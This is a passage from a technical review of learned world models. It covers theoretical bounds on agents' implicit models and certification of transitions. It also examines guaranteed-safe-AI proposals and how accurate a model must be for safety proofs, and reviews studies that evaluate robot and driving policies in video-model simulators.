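In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the premise is also unrealistic. They prove that no imperfect agent without memory can keep its failure rate under a fixed bound below 1 for goals of every depth. Suppose an agent achieves 96% of the best possible success rate at a task. If the goal is to complete the task 17 times, returning to the start each time, the agent achieves at most 0.96¹⁷, or about half, of the best possible rate. This ratio approaches zero as the number of repetitions grows.

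This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who assume a failure rate only up to a fixed depth and allow the agent a memory. But it shows that deeper goals may not give better estimates. The bound depends on (n − 1)(1 − δ), and if the success ratio shrinks with every repetition, this product eventually falls as n grows.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying the agent's knowledge of each transition separately. An agent that shops online may have to get a few steps right, such as logging in and submitting the order, while its errors about pages it never visits do no harm. Their questions resemble the earlier ones, but the options are *exactly* r occurrences in N tries and exactly r + 1. A perfect agent switches to r when (r + 1)/(N + 1) rises above P, which places P within a narrow range. For a transition that passes the certification, the error is at most

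1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ), for δ below 0.5.

With N = 50, δ = 0.04 and P = 0.5, this bound is about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the earlier one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 50 is the goal depth in the theorem's statement but the number of tries in its proof, which requires a depth of 101. The table compares both bounds on the same basis.

| Bound for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04 | 24 tries (depth 49) | 50 tries (depth 101) |
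|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Most of the remaining difference arises because the older formula is loose, since the direct calculation for the original questions also gave about 0.03 for 24 tries. Certification doesn't solve the problem of rare transitions either. For P = 0.01 and 50 tries, the new bound is 0.011, still slightly more than the probability itself.

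### A certificate that requires the answer

The algorithm of Lu and colleagues takes a transition's true probability as an input. It finds which probabilities are consistent with the agent's choices at the permitted failure rate, and the transition passes if the true probability is one of them.

This input is hard to avoid, because an agent's choices alone don't show whether its beliefs are correct. Suppose an agent believes that a pump with a worn bearing fails 40% of the time, when the real figure is 20%. Its choices will be perfect for a pump that fails 40% of the time, and the extraction will return about 0.4. In a related result, Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent falls short of the best policy by more than a permitted amount on a set of goals, any model under which its choices fall within that amount must be wrong about at least one transition.

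The method therefore can't certify anything where the true probability is unknown. Lu and colleagues suggest taking the probability from a simulator, logged data or targeted experiments. But estimating a failure chance of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02 takes 400 observed runs, and those runs already give a good estimate without the agent. The certificate is more useful for testing which parts of the environment the agent has learned when the tester already knows the true probabilities. Even then, it checks only the agent's first choice, not whether the agent could carry out the rest of the sequence.

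Lu and colleagues tried the method on ten agents in another environment with 20 states and 5 actions, after 4,000 random training steps. With 50 tries and a permitted failure rate of 0.05, 23% of the tested transitions passed. Those transitions had much lower errors than the others, but this is weak evidence for the method. A transition passes only if the agent's choices fit the true probability, which almost guarantees a low error.

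Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in parts of a 625-cell maze that the agent's transitions had passed through, and a pen and paper in parts they had not. The agent reached the key and door reliably but often got stuck on the way to the pen and paper. This illustrates why local accuracy matters, but these agents again planned with explicit models, so we would expect them to do better where those models were accurate.

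### When the environment itself changes

So far, the goals have varied while the environment stayed the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier studied agents that face changes in the environment, such as a shift in how common a hidden condition is. They prove that an agent whose regret stays within a bound across a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which describes which variables influence which others. If the agent is optimal under all the changes, the model is exact. Researchers already knew the converse, that a causal model is enough to find good policies after a change.

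A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a pump's vibration and temperature tend to rise together within the same period. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination, but these are nearly always the same whether vibration causes heat or heat causes vibration. An agent can reach every goal in this environment without knowing which is true. If someone fits a damper that stops the vibration, the agent has to know whether the pump will also run cooler.

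Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. This difference depends on which actions the agent has. If the agent could fit a damper, the transition probabilities would already include the damper's effect on temperature, and an agent good enough at deep goals would have had to learn that effect.

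## Can a learned world model stand in for reality in safety tests?

A learned model can replace reality in a safety test in two ways. Engineers can run a policy inside the model and count its failures, as they would in a hand-built simulator. They can also assume the model is accurate and prove that the policy's chance of causing harm stays below some limit. Researchers have tested robot policies in learned simulators and compared the results with real trials. Safety proofs exist for systems whose surroundings engineers can describe by hand, but proofs that rely on a learned model of an open environment are still a proposal.

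### Safety proofs that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper argues that testing alone can't give this assurance, because testers can miss a serious failure and conditions can change after the test.

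The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where feasible, it also has to err on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as a video model, is on the lowest level that includes a model. Higher levels include causal models that human experts have fully audited and models formally verified against the laws of physics.

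Critics doubt that anyone can model real environments accurately enough. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the "dependability" perspective, which holds that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by machine-learned perception, as in an autonomous vehicle. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the original proposal, answers more objections, including Andrew Dickson's point that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its onboard software but not the landing.

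Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also point out that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Their boldest argument is that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

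That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs good predictions only about the course it takes and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Many accidents also involve no accurate planning. The point about assumptions is sound, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

### How accurate the model has to be

Suppose a verifier proves that a policy fails with probability at most p over H steps in the model. If the model's one-step error is at most e, the earlier bound on rollout error means that the real probability of failure can be as high as

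p + He.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula, in which a policy that never fails in the model has at least a (1 − e)ᴴ chance of staying safe in reality. The table applies this formula to 1,000 steps. It also shows how many steps without a mismatch between model and reality would be needed to establish each error level with 95% confidence, if every mismatch were visible.

| One-step error e | Guaranteed chance of safety over 1,000 steps | Clean steps needed |
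|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 3 billion |

The last column comes from the chance of seeing no mismatch in n steps, (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/e. Keeping the added risk below one in a million over 1,000 steps requires a one-step error below one in a billion. Showing that the error is that low takes about three billion steps without a mismatch, or 95 years for a single robot at one step per second.

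Real mismatches are much harder to detect. If the model gives a 1% chance that a gripper slips and the real chance is higher by one in a billion, no single slip would reveal the error. Estimating the real chance with a standard error of one in a billion would take about 10 quadrillion steps, and those steps would provide evidence only about the situations in which they occurred. Also, e covers only the model's predictions of what happens next, but *Towards Safe World Models* describes how errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution and later updates.

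Testing the policy directly would take just as many steps. Three million episodes of 1,000 steps each, all without a failure, would show with 95% confidence that the policy fails less than once in a million episodes. A model validated only by trials therefore saves no steps if there is only one policy to test. But an error bound for all states and actions would also apply to every later policy, while direct testing would have to start again for each one. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where 2,500 robot trials took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, three million would take 120,000 hours.

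### What reduces the burden

One option is a conservative model, which gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, it might put a worn pump's probability of failure between 0.1 and 0.3 in each run. A verifier then has to assume the worst case, a 66% chance of failure over three runs, although the true chance is 49%. If the true probability is always inside the range, the term He disappears because the proof already covers that probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in a set.

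Someone still has to show that the range is correct, and a range that is too wide makes the guarantee useless. A critic quoted in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says it is absurd to claim that ranges can be both correct and narrow enough to be informative. The post's example of a useful simplification is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulator that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This was good enough to beat most human players, according to the post, but it had no certified error bound, so the example doesn't settle whether such ranges are possible.

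Known physics can also reduce the number of steps that depend on a learned model. Suppose trusted equations cover 990 of the 1,000 steps, and a learned component covers the 10 in which the robot touches an object. The permitted error in each of those 10 steps rises to one in ten million, and 30 million tests of the component without an error would be enough. But physics alone isn't enough to answer every safety question. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on facts about human cells.

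The bound can also be limited to the states the policy visits, since errors in other states don't affect how it performs. This can make the bound far smaller, but the guarantee then holds only for that policy.

Run-time checks compare incoming observations with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler, trusted controller when they disagree. The post describes a related design in which the verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead and show that the trusted controller could still recover. These short proofs are easier, but their errors still add up over 1,000 steps unless the monitor catches them. If it caught 99.9% of mismatches in time, the permitted one-step error would rise from one in a billion to one in a million. To establish that catch rate with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 mismatches without missing one.

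A cautious monitor can also keep a robot from finishing its task. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares two ways of handling errors in the world model of a robot arm working near a vase. UNISafe, an existing method that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, had the lowest failure rate but often stopped the arm before the task was done. The paper's own method uses observations to estimate how wrong the model is, which allowed the arm to back away from the vase and continue.

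Efforts to put guaranteed safe AI into practice have shifted towards software. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, its director, Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and will focus first on cybersecurity. This focus makes sense given the numbers above, because the rules of a computer program are written down and don't have to be estimated from trials. The plan still includes physical systems, but tools that can model them at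 the required scale are still a goal of the programme, which runs until the end of 2027.

### Robot policies tested in video models

The most detailed comparison of a learned simulator with real robots is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained the video model Veo 2 on robot data to predict four camera views from the current images and a planned sequence of robot poses. They then ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in the simulator, on five tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. Across the whole study, the researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

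The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low.

The researchers also used an image editor to change the starting scenes and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects to handle would reduce success the most, followed by a new background and then added distractions. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. This is weak evidence by itself, because it covers only four kinds of change, and unrelated numbers would reach a correlation that high about 7% of the time.

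Two later studies used policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies on real hardware. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies on 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. Its *mean maximum rank violation* was 0.002. This is the largest real difference in success rate between a policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, averaged over all policies. *OSCAR* (2026) also found a significant correlation, with seven policies and 65 sessions.

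In both studies, the model received the first image and the actions the policy had already chosen, so the policy never had to respond to generated images. Those actions may also reveal how an attempt went, for instance when the robot reached for an object twice. A closed-loop test, where the policy acts on the model's own images, is more demanding. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies this way on 17 tasks. When the researchers cut the computing steps for each prediction to two, the policy Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in the models trained only to reconstruct images, the reverse of their real order. The models trained to represent change over time kept the correct order.

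How well a simulator agrees with reality also depends on which policies are tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

### A correct ranking can hide wrong failure rates

Suppose three policies fail in 40%, 20% and 10% of real trials, and a simulator predicts 20%, 10% and 5%. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real rates, but each predicted failure rate is half the real one. These results are good enough for choosing between the policies, but not for deciding whether any of them is safe enough. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of predicted values as a central requirement for policy evaluation, alongside ranking.

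Simulators can predict success rates that are too low or too high. Choromanski and colleagues' simulator underestimated them. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks, and both simulators overestimated success rates. No standard correction would therefore work for every simulator.

*DreamTrue* (2026) shows how a world model can overestimate a policy's success. It tested four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version, and used a physics simulator as ground truth. The baseline video model often showed a successful result after a failed grasp. A line fitted to its predictions gave a success rate of about 9% when the true rate was zero. DreamTrue's additional training cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. After this training, the average bias was only 0.4 points because overestimates and underestimates mostly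 cancelled out. An error of seven points is small enough for many comparisons between policies, but far larger than any failure rate acceptable in a safety-critical system.

Rare failures are even harder to assess, because too few of them occur in the real trials used for comparison. If a policy completed 90 real trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence. A study of this size can't show whether a simulator reproduces failures that happen once in 10,000 trials. Running more simulated trials won't help if the simulator leaves those outcomes out, as the video models in the dice and roulette tests often did. Ranking policies by how often they succeed can also favor the wrong one, since the policy that finishes more tasks may cause more rare but serious accidents.

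Judging the videos adds another source of error. Ma and colleagues joined about 324,000 segments of simulated robot video into longer episodes, and people scored each episode from 0 to 3 on whether it predicted the real outcome and how realistic it looked. A vision-language model trained to imitate these scores matched the human score exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. Such a judge is useful for comparing simulators, but not for counting rare failures. If a policy fails once in a million attempts and the judge wrongly reports a failure in one of every 1,000 safe attempts, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about a thousand to one.

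Automatic measures of video quality can also mislead. Ma and colleagues found that background consistency had a correlation of −0.45 with their human score, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78, though this is partly because the human score also rewards good-looking videos. When the researchers extended rollouts to 40 seconds, many models that started well drifted, with objects changing identity or the viewpoint shifting.

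A learned simulator is more useful for finding hazards than for ruling them out. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with dangerous objects or people in them and looked for unsafe behaviour by a robot policy. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop that still had scissors lying on it. They then reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary real test. But if the search finds nothing, the policy may still be unsafe, because the simulator could be wrong about the cases where the policy fails.

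### Learned simulators for driving

Driving companies have also built learned simulators. Wayve's GAIA-3 generates driving scenes, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* reports that policy evaluation is one of GAIA-3's intended uses. Another system, OmniDreams, generates what the car's sensors would detect, while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, handles the traffic and physics. This limits the learned part to appearance, so a generated image can mislead the driving policy but can't directly make a car pass through a wall.

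These descriptions explain what the systems are for and how they work, but not how closely their simulated crash rates match real cars' crash rates. A published comparison would need simulated and real rates for the same driving software on the same roads, over enough distance to include serious crashes.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that failed once every million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive three million miles without one. They also point out that the result may not last, because human drivers could start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars. A simulator built from earlier traffic would have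 the same problem.

### When an imperfect model can be used safely

The robot studies compared a handful of existing policies. Training a new policy inside a model is riskier, because the search covers a continuous range of policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a model *exploitable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. They prove that when the search includes all small variations on a policy, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or unless the model or reality gives them all the same value. Limiting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

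The proof relies on small changes to a policy, such as replacing pump bearings slightly more often. If a change improves the policy in the model but makes it worse in reality, the old and new policies form a misranked pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that at least one policy has such a change unless the ranking of all policies is the same in the model and in reality.

Many of these reversals are too small to matter. They therefore define a weaker standard, which allows reversals up to a margin m. A model fails this standard only if it prefers one policy by more than m while reality prefers the other by more than m. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the one-step error is at most e, the model is sure to meet the standard as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

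½ [ 1 + m + √((1 − m)² + 4m/e) ].

A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(m/e). For the earlier pump model with a one-step error of 0.02, a margin of one period's income allows an effective horizon of about eight periods. Planning over 100 periods with the same margin would require a one-step error of about 0.0001. The longer formula comes from Lobel and Parr's bound and can't be improved in general.

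Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved these results, but only for environments with finitely many states and actions, and the user has to know e for every one of them. Meeting the standard also doesn't limit the operator's loss to m, because two policies may score almost equally in the model when one is much better in reality. By the earlier regret argument, an operator who follows the model's highest-scoring policy within the safe horizon can lose up to 2m.

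### Certificates that change with the agent

A guarantee limited to the states a policy visits becomes outdated when the policy changes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. Existing estimates of how much a model loses by merging states usually assume that the data come from a fixed policy or cover every state, and neither is true for the shortcut.

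Delgrange proposes certificates that the agent updates as it learns. Each would rate how far to trust the model in one region, based on the data collected there. The agent would plan fewer steps ahead where the certificate is weak, and the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had gathered more evidence. If traffic in the warehouse changed and the safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject a new policy or send the robot to collect data.

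One component, *safe policy improvement*, already works in environments small enough to list every state, though it needs a great deal of data. It keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in all of them. According to Delgrange, recent work extends the theory to neural networks but doesn't provide a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions. Delgrange's paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiment with the full system.

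Updating a certificate doesn't remove the need for evidence about rare events. If the robot used the shortcut 30 times under supervision and never met a forklift, the chance of meeting one on the next trip could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. Frequent updates also add chances for error. If the robot relies on 20 certificates in turn and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, about one will be wrong on average, so each must meet a stricter standard than a certificate issued once.
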